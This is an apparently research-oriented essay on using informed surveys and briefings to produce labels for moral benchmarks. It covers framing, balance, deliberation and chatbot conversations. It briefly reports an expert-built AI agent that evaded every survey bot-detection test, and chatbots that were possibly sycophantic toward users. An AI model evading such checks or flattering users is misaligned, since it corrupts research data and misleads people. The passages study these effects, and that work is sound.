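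Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It evaded every test it attempted, but needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid people $1. Using such an agent would therefore lose money, but that deterrent would disappear if agents became cheap enough to run.

### Respondents who ask a chatbot

A respondent can also paste the briefing into a chatbot and ask for the quiz answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 completed studies. These users had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the studies, and the rate had not risen in more than three years. The 5% who did so most often accounted for 64% of the cases.

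The figure may be too low for informed surveys. Respondents got help from ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies, and a survey with a briefing is likely to be both. About half of the cases of help involved knowledge or reasoning, including reading comprehension. The researchers could also see only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of these participants used another AI service more than once a month. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This does not prove they used a chatbot, but many of the answers looked machine-written.

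A correct quiz answer could mean that the respondent read the briefing, read a chatbot's summary of it, or read neither. A respondent who read a summary may be well informed, but the researcher has never seen that summary, and it may omit an argument. Time spent on the page can't distinguish these cases, because pasting the briefing into a chatbot and waiting for a reply also take time.

Researchers can make it harder for respondents to feed a briefing to an AI model by blocking copying and showing the text as an image or video, though Rilla and colleagues note that some models can read screenshots. Rilla and colleagues regard live video sessions with spoken answers as the most reliable verification, but these require staff. Rejecting AI-assisted work would at least remove the reward for it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 cases of such work in which the instructions had explicitly banned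 AI and researchers had already decided whether to accept the submission. The researchers had paid for all 60.

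## Who writes the briefing and how it is framed

A respondent who reads a whole briefing can still weigh only what its writer included. In the 1997 test of the choice questionnaire, different information led people to make different choices, so the writer partly controls the label. The writer decides which options to offer, which facts to include, how many arguments to give each side, what order to put them in, and whether to name the people who make them. Most experiments on these decisions concern politics, though a few involve moral questions.

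### Options and facts

Adding an option can change how people judge the options already there. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, gave people trolley-style dilemmas with and without extra options that should have made no difference. The extra options influenced the judgments of professional philosophers as well as laypeople.

In the charity item, a writer might mention that the charity could tell the child's true story with a better photograph. Respondents would probably then judge exaggeration more harshly, because it would seem unnecessary. Unlike the extra options in the experiment, this option is relevant if the charity really has it. But the original item doesn't mention it, so briefed respondents would be answering a slightly different question from the one the language model was given.

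Readers can also take facts as hints about what matters. If a briefing states how much extra money exaggerated appeals raise, someone who had thought only about honesty may infer that the money matters too, while others may ignore the hint. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, a review of research on citizens' assemblies, warns that people may use expert information selectively to confirm what they already believe.

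### When opposing arguments cancel out

An issue frame presents a question by stressing one consideration over others. Hartman and Weber (2009) note that early researchers largely assumed the public would adopt whatever frames politicians and the media used. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected that most experiments showed people only one frame, whereas in real politics people hear both sides. When asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally, 85% of respondents were in favour if the question stressed free speech, but only 45% if it stressed the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations mostly took the side that fitted their existing values.

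A briefing that includes both sides can still sway readers if one side's argument is stronger. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then showed other people different combinations of arguments about a hate-group rally and a plan to limit urban growth. Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out, leaving opinion close to where it was without either. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one. The weak argument sometimes backfired, pushing people further towards the other side. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated.

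In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 framing experiments. The effects on political attitudes were medium-sized overall but small when people saw competing frames.

A briefing with one argument on each side can still be lopsided. Suppose the charity briefing argues that the extra money will pay for vaccinations, and replies only that exaggerated stories are often badly written. A stronger reply would be that donors are giving because of a lie. The writer can find such mismatches by having a separate group rate each argument, or by showing each argument alone and measuring how much it changes the average answer.

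Arguments matched for persuasiveness may not be equally good, because an argument can persuade by appealing to fear or prejudice. If one side has better reasons, a writer who pairs each of them with an equally persuasive reply hides that difference from respondents.

### Order and named sources

The effect of argument order depends on timing. Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, presented the two sides of a damages trial and varied the gaps between the first case, the second case and the verdict. When people received the cases back to back and gave their verdict a week later, the first case had the advantage. The advantage shifted to the second case when it came a week after the first and people gave their verdict immediately after it. Order made little difference when people received the cases back to back and gave their verdict immediately.

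An ordinary informed survey resembles that last condition, so order may not matter much. A survey that adds a wait of several days is closer to the first condition, and could favour whichever side the briefing presented first. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) likewise found that people who receive opposing political messages weeks apart usually give more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one has faded.

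Having the last word can also matter within a single interview. In surveys on political tolerance and race, James Gibson, Paul Sniderman and other political scientists had interviewers argue against whatever position the respondent had just taken. On average, between a third and a half of respondents changed their position. Stanley and colleagues found that people shifted much less when they read reasons against a moral decision they had just made. People may hold moral decisions more firmly, or they may find an interviewer harder to resist than a page of text. Researchers can randomise the order of the arguments, as they can with scenarios, so that neither side always has the last word.

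Names can have a much larger effect. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, asked American students about welfare proposals. Once they knew which party supported a proposal, they tended to follow their own party whether the proposal was generous or harsh, and they believed they had judged it on its content. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that when people read a detailed description of a policy, its content generally affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did. A full briefing may limit the influence of names, but it doesn't remove it. Levine and Stephenson asked students in Canada and the United States about cutting government programmes to deal with debt, and the named source affected opinion in both countries.

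The simplest solution is to leave names off the arguments. Naming the sources of disputed facts is more useful, because readers have good reason to trust an estimate less if it comes from an organisation that would profit from being believed.

### Review by advocates of both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs online surveys called policymaking simulations. Respondents learn about a proposal, rate the arguments for and against it, then make a recommendation. According to the program's *What is Public Consultation?*, policymakers and advocates on different sides can propose information and arguments, then approve the final text. The program also consults senior congressional staffers from both parties. Voice of the People, its nonpartisan partner, says about a third of past participants reconsidered their positions (Maryland Matters, *In effort to improve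 public policy*).

Participants' own reports of rethinking are weak evidence, but the Program for Public Consultation has also published its results beside those of ordinary polls on similar proposals. One of the ordinary polls, described in the program's *Common Ground National Questionnaire 2026* (2026), surveyed 2,509 members of volunteer panels in February 2026.

| Proposal | In favour after a briefing | In favour without one, February 2026 |
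|---|---|---|
| Renew larger health insurance subsidies | 67% (July 2024) | 81% |
| Stop large corporations from buying single-family homes | 67% (October 2025) | 80% |
| Limit drug prices to those in other developed countries | 78% (July 2024) | 86% |
| Spend $40 billion on housing for people with low incomes | 74% (October 2025) | 74% |
| Spend $13 billion more a year on addiction treatment | 80% (July 2024) | 75% |

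Across 12 healthcare, housing and family proposals on the list, support was on average five percentage points lower after a briefing than before it. A majority favoured every proposal both before and after, so a label based on the majority verdict would not have changed. But the list can't show how often briefings reverse a majority, because it includes only positions that majorities of both parties supported after a briefing.

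We also cannot attribute the whole five points to the briefings, since the dates and wording differ. The insurance subsidies had expired by the time of the February poll, and the question mentioned a major increase in costs for people who would lose them.

Even a fair briefing could lower support for a popular proposal. Suppose 80 of 100 people are in favour. If the arguments against persuade a tenth of the supporters, and the arguments for persuade a tenth of the opponents, support falls to 80 − 8 + 2 = 74. So a fall of this size isn't evidence that the briefing was biased. It isn't evidence of careful thought either, because support would fall by the same amount if a tenth of each group changed their answers at random.

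Advocates are well placed to notice when a briefing leaves out their best argument or misstates a fact that helps them, but they have less reason to notice that a third position is missing. A bill in Congress usually has organised supporters and opponents, but many moral scenarios don't. In the charity item, fundraisers and donors might both have advocates while the child's family has none.

Organisers of deliberative polls also have advisory groups check their briefings, and the Stanford Woods Institute reports that participants rate the materials very highly. These ratings are reassuring about tone, but participants can't easily tell when the materials omit an argument they haven't seen before.

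### A statement written by citizens

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, voters who have just deliberated write the briefing. A panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, chosen to reflect the state's population, spends four or five days on one ballot measure. They question advocates and independent experts, discuss the measure in small groups, and write a one-page statement with the main facts and the strongest accurate arguments on each side. The state then prints the statement in the official pamphlet sent to every registered voter.

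*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 panels in five states. Researchers randomly varied what 10,872 voters read before an election, then asked them whether factual claims about the ballot measure were true or false. Reading the panel's statement raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers by about 8. Another comparison in the article implies a larger gain, from 44% correct without the statement to about 60% with it.

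Voters who read only the citizens' statement answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for those who read only the guide written by state officials. On a partly different set of measures, adding the statement to the guide raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 60%. Gastil and colleagues point out that officials often use technical language and that their concern for neutrality can make a guide less relevant to the decision. The statement helped more when readers had faith in public deliberation, so some of its advantage may come from who wrote it.

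Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 measures. Of the 69 individual claims with enough data to test, readers did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. If the statement had no effect, chance would produce one or two such declines among 69 tests, and none of the three remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

There is less evidence on votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports an online experiment on a measure to impose mandatory minimum sentences. Reading the Review's statement changed what people knew and how they weighed competing values, and made them less inclined to vote for the measure. A telephone survey found a similar link between using the statement and how people voted, though some results were mixed.

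This was also the one measure on which the later pooled analysis found no improvement in accuracy. People may have changed their votes because of arguments about values, which a true-or-false quiz doesn't measure, or because they followed the panel. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, considers following a panel a better shortcut than following a party because the panel's members have studied the question. But a label should record the respondents' own judgment, so a benchmark briefing shouldn't reveal which side its writers took.

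A panel like this could also supply the deliberated answer needed to calculate a recovered share, if researchers recorded how its members would vote before and after the review. A single panel would give a poor estimate, though, because with 24 members and an even split, the margin of error on the final vote is about 20 percentage points.

### What balance means for a moral question

Both procedures assume that people can agree on which facts bear on the question, but moral disagreements are often about which facts do. An invented example is the item "Is it acceptable to buy eggs from caged hens if other eggs cost twice as much?"

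One argument against trying to write a balanced briefing is that deciding which facts are relevant requires moral judgment. Facts about how hens behave in cages matter only if the hens' suffering matters. Someone who thinks it doesn't will see including these facts as taking a side, but leaving them out would take the other side. It's also hard to decide how many sides there are. On whether a state may permit slavery, giving both sides equal space would make it look like an open question, while a one-sided text would assume the answer the survey is supposed to collect. Every label from briefed respondents therefore contains some of the writer's moral judgment. The briefing may make this harder to see, because the result looks like the respondents' own considered view.

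One argument for a briefing is that without it, people rely on whatever they remember from advertisements, campaigns and the news, and nobody has checked any of it. The writer can include hens' suffering without deciding whether hens matter, as long as a serious moral position treats their suffering as relevant. Lindell cites a similar rule by Dryzek and Niemeyer, under which a citizens' assembly should include every viewpoint from which people criticise a policy, but not in proportion to how many people hold it. People who disagree about whether hens matter can still agree on the size of a cage and the price of eggs. If the researchers publish the briefing, critics can object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with respondents' unstated assumptions.

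The case in favour is more convincing when people accept the same facts but weigh them differently, as they probably do in the charity item, than when they disagree about who or what counts morally. In that kind of disagreement, almost any fact draws attention to one side's concerns. For such items, publishing the snap answers next to the briefed ones would be more honest than presenting a single briefed label as neutral.

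### The two-team check

A benchmark builder can measure how much the writer matters by having two teams brief respondents on the same items:

1. Choose about 40 items at random, and recruit two teams with different moral outlooks. Teams from the same philosophy department might leave out the same arguments.
2. Give both teams the same instructions and length limit, and don't let them see each other's work. They also shouldn't draft with the same language model, because any bias in its text could then affect both briefings.
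3. For each item, randomly assign respondents to read team A's briefing, team B's briefing or neither.
4. Compare the average answers.

Two averages would differ somewhat even if the briefings were identical, because different people gave the answers. The builder has to subtract this sampling noise:

(typical team difference)² = average of (A − B)² − average sampling variance of (A − B)

Suppose individual answers on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 3, and 100 people read each briefing. The sampling variance of the difference between two teams' averages is 9/100 + 9/100 = 0.18. If the squared difference is 0.50 on average, subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.32, so the typical difference due to the writers is √0.32, or about 0.57 points. If reading a briefing moves the average by only 0.8 points compared with no briefing, a 0.57-point difference between writers is a serious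 problem.

The builder should also average the differences without squaring them. If team A's labels are usually more permissive than team B's, the teams' moral outlooks may be influencing the text. If the differences cancel out, the teams probably chose different facts or arguments for particular items.

Recruiting more respondents won't solve the problem, because they would all read the same text. With the figures above, half of the 0.32 comes from each team, so the choice of team adds a variance of 0.16 to every label. The standard errors are then:

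| Design | Standard error of the label |
|---|---|
| One team, 100 respondents | 0.50 |
| One team, 1,000 respondents | 0.41 |
| Two teams, 50 respondents each | 0.41 |
| Two teams, 100 respondents each | 0.35 |

In this example, splitting 100 respondents between two briefings is as good as giving one briefing to 1,000.

When labels are majority verdicts, the builder can count how many differ between the group that read team A's briefing and the group that read team B's. Some would differ even if both groups had read the same text, so a third group should also read team A's briefing. If six of the 40 labels differ between the teams' briefings but only two differ between the two groups that read team A's, the change of writers probably accounts for about four of the six.

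If the two teams' labels differ by more than chance would explain, the teams can write a joint briefing that both approve, as the advocates do in Maryland, and the builder can test it on new respondents. If the teams can't agree on a briefing, the builder should publish both labels and not score a model as wrong for matching either one.

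## Unequal effects across education, knowledge and party

A briefing can work better for some readers than for others, even if advocates on every side have approved it. People who know little about a subject have the most to learn from the briefing, but they may also find it harder to use. If that difficulty outweighs their greater need, the briefing mainly helps people who were already well equipped to use it, and the label mixes their informed answers with other people's snap answers. The evidence on this comes from policy questions and elections, not moral dilemmas.

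### Education and involvement

In the Dutch electricity survey of 991 people, van Knippenberg and Daamen ranked the ten permitted combinations of options by each respondent's own ratings to see how far down that ranking the person's choice fell. The last column of the table covers the 202 respondents who later chose again without the cards.

| Education | Chose their top-ranked combination | Chose from the lower half of their ranking | Options replaced two months later (out of 2) |
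|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 20% | 1.13 |
| Medium | 48% | 15% | 0.77 |
| High | 55% | 7% | 0.51 |
| *Picking at random* | 10% | 50% | 1.24 |

The last row is a calculation, included for comparison. People with little education clearly did better than chance, so the briefing was of some use to them. But one in five chose a combination that their own ratings placed in the lower half, three times the rate among the highly educated. Involvement in the energy issue made a similar difference. In the more involved half of the sample, 54% chose their top-ranked combination, compared with 47% in the less involved half.

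The differences in stability are larger. Respondents with little education and little involvement replaced 1.21 options on average, almost as many as if they had picked at random both times. Those with little education but more involvement replaced 0.91. These subgroups are small, and van Knippenberg and Daamen note that better-educated people may have steadier views on energy with or without a briefing. Still, a label based on the first survey would have recorded choices that many of the least educated respondents had changed two months later.

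Less educated respondents nevertheless reported a larger effect on their opinions from the questionnaire than highly educated respondents did (3.67 versus 2.90 on a seven-point scale). The less educated may have had more to learn, or been more willing to admit a change. These reports were almost uncorrelated with how well people's choices matched their ratings (r = −0.03), so they are a poor indicator of who used the information.

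Nobody in this survey chose before reading the cards, so it shows how well people used the briefing but not how much it changed their choices. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, measured change at a deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Social background did not explain who changed their vote, but the people who knew most at the end had moved furthest towards "yes". The analysis used final knowledge as a stand-in for learning, so some of these people may have known the facts already. In the immigration trial by Minozzi and colleagues, discussion also added about as much for non-graduates as for graduates. Live events may therefore reduce some of the differences that remain after a written briefing, though no study here tested both on the same question.

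### Facts that move opinion and facts that don't

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used ordinary survey data and randomised experiments to study how single facts affect people's views about policy. The facts included whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the American federal budget went to foreign aid. They had a significant influence, which was greatest among people who already knew most about politics in general, presumably because these people could see what the fact implied for the policy. This fits the Dutch result that better-educated people made more use of the cards.

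A year earlier, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, had found that six facts together made no difference. They telephoned 1,160 people in Illinois about welfare and assigned most of them at random to three groups of about 300:

- Interviewers read six facts to the first group, such as the share of families on welfare and the average yearly payment. They introduced each one with "Have you heard that…?".
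- The second group took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts and said how confident they were of each answer.
- The third group received nothing.

All three groups then said whether they supported cutting welfare and limiting it to two years. People who had heard the facts held much the same views as those who had received nothing.

Kuklinski and colleagues explain this by distinguishing uninformed people, who have no belief about a fact, from misinformed people, who confidently hold a wrong one. Only 3% of those who took the quiz got more than half of the facts right. Among people who correctly put the share of families on welfare at 7%, 47% were very or fairly confident in their answer, compared with 74% of those who put it at 25%. If the people who are most wrong are also the most confident, a correction made without emphasis may have little effect on them.

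But the null result has other possible explanations. Most people overestimated how much welfare cost, so the correct figure should have made them more favourable to it. They also underestimated how many mothers had been on welfare for more than eight years, and correcting that could have made them less favourable. The effects of some of the six facts may therefore have cancelled out. Respondents also may not have realised that the interviewer was correcting them, because "Have you heard that…?" sounds like a question about the news.

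Kuklinski and colleagues then tried a blunter method, with a single fact, on students at Iowa State University:

1. The students estimated what percentage of the national budget went to welfare.
2. They said what percentage should go to it.
3. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the true figure, about 1%. For most, this was lower than both of their own figures.
4. Later, all of them said whether they wanted welfare cut.

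Among students who never heard the true figure, those who thought welfare took far more than it should were much keener to cut it. Among those who heard it, this link disappeared, and support for welfare spending was higher overall. The effect was greatest among students who would otherwise have opposed the spending most, where a theory of stubborn resistance predicts the smallest effect.

The experiment analysed only 66 students, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. By asking students for their preferred level before giving them the correct figure, the researchers practically worked out the implication for them. That might help readers who struggle to connect facts with conclusions, but on a moral question it would also steer them. A briefing could safely borrow the first and third steps, asking for an estimate and then giving the correct figure. In the charity item, respondents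 could guess how much extra money exaggerated appeals raise, then see the answer.

### Do partisans resist the facts?

The most pessimistic explanation for failed briefings is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits what they want to believe. In extreme cases, a correction backfires and pushes people further from the truth. If this were common, briefings would widen the disagreement between opposing groups, and the average of all their answers would describe neither group.

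Kuklinski and colleagues expected strong partisans, who tended to be the most misinformed people in Illinois, to respond less to the six facts than other people did. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The study found no overall effect of the facts, so it was poorly suited to detecting differences in the effect between groups.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people of different parties get the same information, they mostly change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. The newsletter Slow Boring cites the book as evidence that information rarely backfires, and gives two examples, the first helping a cause of the left and the second a cause of the right. Americans who learn how little of the budget goes to foreign aid become less keen to cut that aid, and those who learn what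 teachers earn become less keen to give them a raise.

Information can change opinion in both parties without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose that 70% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's want to cut foreign aid, and that after a briefing on its true cost the figures are 60% and 20%. Both groups have moved by ten points, but the parties are still 40 points apart, so someone who saw only the second pair of figures might conclude that the facts had no effect. Researchers can detect the change only if they compare each party's supporters with a control group from the same party.

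The evidence supports Coppock's position better than a general claim of partisan resistance, but the effect of a briefing on a moral question remains uncertain. Party labels are one complication, because people who see them tend to follow their own party, as Cohen's students did. A briefing without party names should move partisans more nearly in parallel than one that includes them.

Balanced briefings add another complication because they offer each side something to agree with, whereas a single fact about foreign aid supports one side. Supporters and opponents could then move apart without anyone rejecting a fact, because they weigh the same arguments differently. Something like this happened in the German experiment on voting rights for foreigners, where balanced arguments lowered support mostly among people already sceptical.

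### Simulating an informed public

Some political scientists avoid the problem of unread or unevenly used briefings by not briefing anyone. They estimate what people would think if they knew more, using an existing survey that recorded respondents' opinions, their backgrounds and their scores on a quiz about politics. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

approval = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *dKX*

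*K* is knowledge, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. *X* is a personal characteristic, such as living in the countryside (1) or in a city (0). The last term, the interaction, allows knowledge to affect the two groups differently. Once the researchers have estimated *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, they set *K* to 1 for everyone, leave *X* as it is, and average the predictions. Real models include many characteristics, and for yes-or-no questions they use a curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 100%.

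As an invented example, take the earlier item on whether it is acceptable to buy eggs from caged hens, with a quiz on how farmers keep them. Suppose the estimates are

approval = 0.70 − 0.20*K* − 0.10*X* + 0.30*KX*

| | Share of population | Average knowledge | Approve now | Predicted with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (*X* = 0) | 60% | 0.4 | 62% | 50% |
| Countryside (*X* = 1) | 40% | 0.5 | 65% | 70% |
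| Everyone | 100% | 0.44 | 63.2% | 58% |

Full knowledge lowers approval by 12 points in the city and raises it by 5 in the countryside. Much of this cancels out, so the overall average falls by only 5.2 points. A model without the interaction between knowledge and location would not have shown these opposite effects.

*How smart is the American voter?* describes how Bartels used this approach in 1996 to compare Americans' votes in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". He rejected the idea that uninformed voters' errors cancel out in a large electorate. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same approach to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 national election surveys. He concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because knowledge is low on average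 and unevenly spread across social groups. A label based on snap answers would misrepresent that mix in the same way.

The simulation assumes that an uninformed person who learned more would come to think like an informed person of the same age, income, religion and so on. But informed people also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. They may be more interested in politics, reason more easily, or have friends with different opinions. In the egg example, some city people may have read about hens because they care about animals. Their concern would explain both their knowledge and their disapproval, and teaching the same facts to an indifferent neighbour might not change the neighbour's opinion.

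This is a serious problem in practice, because when political scientists use other techniques that allow for such differences, the estimated effect of information often shrinks to between a quarter and a half of its original size. In the example, approval with full knowledge would then be between 60.6% and 61.9%, hardly different from the snap answer.

Gilens found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture the effect of policy-specific facts. Someone can name every party leader and still wrongly believe that foreign aid takes a fifth of the budget. A simulation that sets general knowledge to its maximum therefore gives everyone the views of people who may be wrong about the fact most relevant to the policy.

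Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied the simulation and the deliberative poll to the same respondents, which makes this the most relevant comparison for a low-cost substitute. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates of informed opinion, which Sturgis regards as some support for both. In both, knowledge strongly influenced individuals' views. Most of this influence cancelled out in the average, but the average still shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

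The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. The deliberative poll tracks people as they change their minds, so it doesn't depend on comparing informed people with uninformed ones. But where average opinion barely moves, two methods can agree just because both predict little change. Results that are broadly similar across a set of issues can also still include large errors on any one of them, which matters because a label has to be correct for a particular item.

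The simulation would therefore be more useful for deciding which items to brief people on than for producing the labels. Each item would need a quiz on the relevant facts, but many moral items have no such facts to ask about. In a sacrificial dilemma, for example, the scenario supplies all the facts. Researchers could use a score for reasoning ability instead of knowledge, but they would again be assuming that poor reasoners would answer like good ones if they reasoned better.

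### Whose view a label records

A pooled label can hide all these differences. In the invented example below, half the respondents are graduates, and in every row a briefing lowers overall approval from 60% to 50%.

| Pattern | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups move equally | 50% → 40% | 70% → 60% | 20 → 20 points |
| Only graduates move | 50% → 30% | 70% → 70% | 20 → 40 points |
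| Only non-graduates move | 50% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 20 → 0 points |

In the first row, both groups move in parallel. In the second, the briefing may have been too difficult for non-graduates, in which case the label combines graduates' informed view with non-graduates' snap judgment. In the third, graduates may already have known what the briefing told them, which would make the 50% a much better estimate of informed opinion. Other explanations are possible. For example, non-graduates in the second row may have understood the whole briefing and found it unconvincing, and a comprehension quiz would help to show whether they had understood it.

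Unequal movement also makes the label more sensitive to who finishes the survey. If graduates make up 60% of those who finish instead of 50%, the snap average falls from 60% to 58%. In the second row, the briefed average falls twice as much, from 50% to 46%, because the gap between the groups has doubled. Weighting the answers to match the population corrects this only if the non-graduates who finished the survey resemble those who gave up.

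Researchers should therefore report the results for each group before pooling them, and record education, party and prior knowledge before the briefing. Sorting people by a quiz taken afterwards would bias the comparison, because the briefed group's high scorers would include people who had just learned the answers. Deleting people who fail a reading check causes a similar bias.

Measuring these differences reliably for every item would be expensive. Under the assumptions used for the waiting experiment, detecting a difference of 0.6 points between the effects on graduates and non-graduates takes about 1,560 people per group if there are equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size. A benchmark team could more easily estimate the typical difference across a few hundred items, then look closely at those where graduates and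 non-graduates end up on opposite sides of the midpoint. It should publish their answers to those items separately, because a majority verdict would depend mostly on how many graduates the survey recruited.

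## Language model briefings and conversations

A written briefing is the same for every reader, so it can be too hard for some people and tell others nothing new. A language model can explain a point again in simpler words, or deal with the one question a respondent actually has. Researchers have given models four different roles, shown here with the charity item:

| Role | What the model does |
|---|---|
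| Writes a fixed briefing | Drafts a page on exaggerated appeals in advance. Researchers check it, and everyone reads the same text. |
| Answers questions | Replies when a respondent asks, for example, how often donors find out. |
| Asks questions | Asks what the respondent would say to a donor who found out, and offers no opinion. |
| Persuades | Argues for one answer, whatever the respondent thinks. |

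A language model can change roles within a single chat. It gives something close to a briefing when a user asks for pros and cons, but it is persuading when it asks leading questions. Nearly all the evidence concerns politics and policy, and only a few small experiments have studied moral judgments.

### DeliberationBench

Only DeliberationBench, the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, compares conversations with full deliberation. Its 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine of the proposals were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 were about how AI chatbots should behave.

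1. Each of 4,088 Americans from an online panel rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10.
2. Three quarters of them, chosen at random, chatted about that topic with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The others chatted with a model about travel.
3. Everyone rated the proposals again.

The instructions encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner and to explore their own views. The models were told only not to reveal their name or maker. They had no briefing and weren't told to be balanced, so the experiment tested ordinary chatbots that could both answer and ask questions.

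About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for the policy proposals and 1.30 for the chatbot proposals, although some of that is noise. More importantly, average shifts were positively associated with the shifts in the polls for both the policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). There was no such association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

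The p-values show that the association is unlikely to be chance, but not how strong it is. Hewitt and colleagues plot the correlations in their supplement but don't give the values. If their test treated the proposals as independent, p-values of 0.02 for 29 proposals and 0.01 for 36 would each correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.4. If the test allowed for related proposals moving together, the correlations would probably have to be higher to produce the same p-values. At 0.4, the shifts in the polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the shifts after the chats. Sampling noise makes the measured association weaker than the true one, but a researcher who used such chats to predict the deliberated answer to a single item would still often be wrong.

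A correlation also doesn't measure the relative size of the shifts. If chats moved every proposal a tenth as far as deliberation did, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly. Estimating the share of deliberation's effect that chats recover requires the slope, which the paper doesn't report but another team could calculate from its public data.

The standard deviation of opinion rose by 0.11 points after the policy chats and by 0.10 after the chatbot ones, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71).

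The contrast in spread is less certain than it looks. The rise after the chats did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which covers two large online deliberative polls, reports that opinions consistently converged among people who only answered the surveys, while those who deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others, so some of the fall of 0.13 might have happened without deliberation.

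Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, meaning that their replies were what people wanted to hear. If a chatbot's replies favor whichever side a person is already on, supporters and opponents may both become more confident and move further apart, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Three missing pieces limit what a benchmark builder can take from the study:

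- No group read a fixed text, so a page of arguments might have produced the same shifts as ten minutes of chat.
- Nobody answered again later, so the shifts may have faded within days.
- None of the 65 proposals was a moral dilemma. Some come close, such as whether people may use a chatbot in their relationships without telling the other person, but most are about rules and budgets.

All six models also date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. The six had very similar effects on opinion, although people rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Later models may still affect opinion differently.

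### Conversation, search and fixed text

Other experiments partly fill the first gap. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,147 people in the United Kingdom used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four political topics, such as immigration and climate change. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and the search engine users took 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that Americans who used ChatGPT learned about as much as those who used Google, and more than those who had neither.

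In the British experiment, agreement with progressive statements also rose by about the same amount among chatbot users and search users. The cause may therefore be the information itself, or a progressive lean that the models share with the web pages they learned from, rather than a lean found only in the models.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested something closer to a fixed text than a search engine, which lets people choose what they read. They compared a chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide with a digital voter guide. People with the chatbot answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident, and the less informed among them found it easier to get information. That would help because briefings work least well for some of the people who need them most. However, participants used the chatbot or guide while answering the questions, so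 the chatbot may have helped them look things up faster rather than learn more.

The best numbers on how conversation compares with a fixed text come from a persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025). Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, while others talked to the same model for about nine minutes. The conversation moved opinion 41% further than the message with GPT-4o and 52% further with GPT-4.5, so the message alone produced 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect, respectively.

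These percentages use a persuasive chat as the benchmark instead of deliberation, so they are not recovered shares. They do suggest that a text, which researchers can check beforehand, could produce much of a chat's effect on opinion. A longer text might do better, because the same study found that messages with more factual claims were more persuasive, and a nine-minute chat has room for far more claims than 200 words. A fair test would give readers as many facts as the chat does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which concerns the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, includes such a group, which read 15 fact-checked points with citations.

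Another advantage of a fixed text is that everyone receives the same information. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment to a chat reveals the effect of being assigned to it, but not the effect of what the chat contained. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot, but have different conversations because they are different people. Similarly, two respondents who discuss the charity item with the same model may hear different facts, and a critic would have no single document to check.

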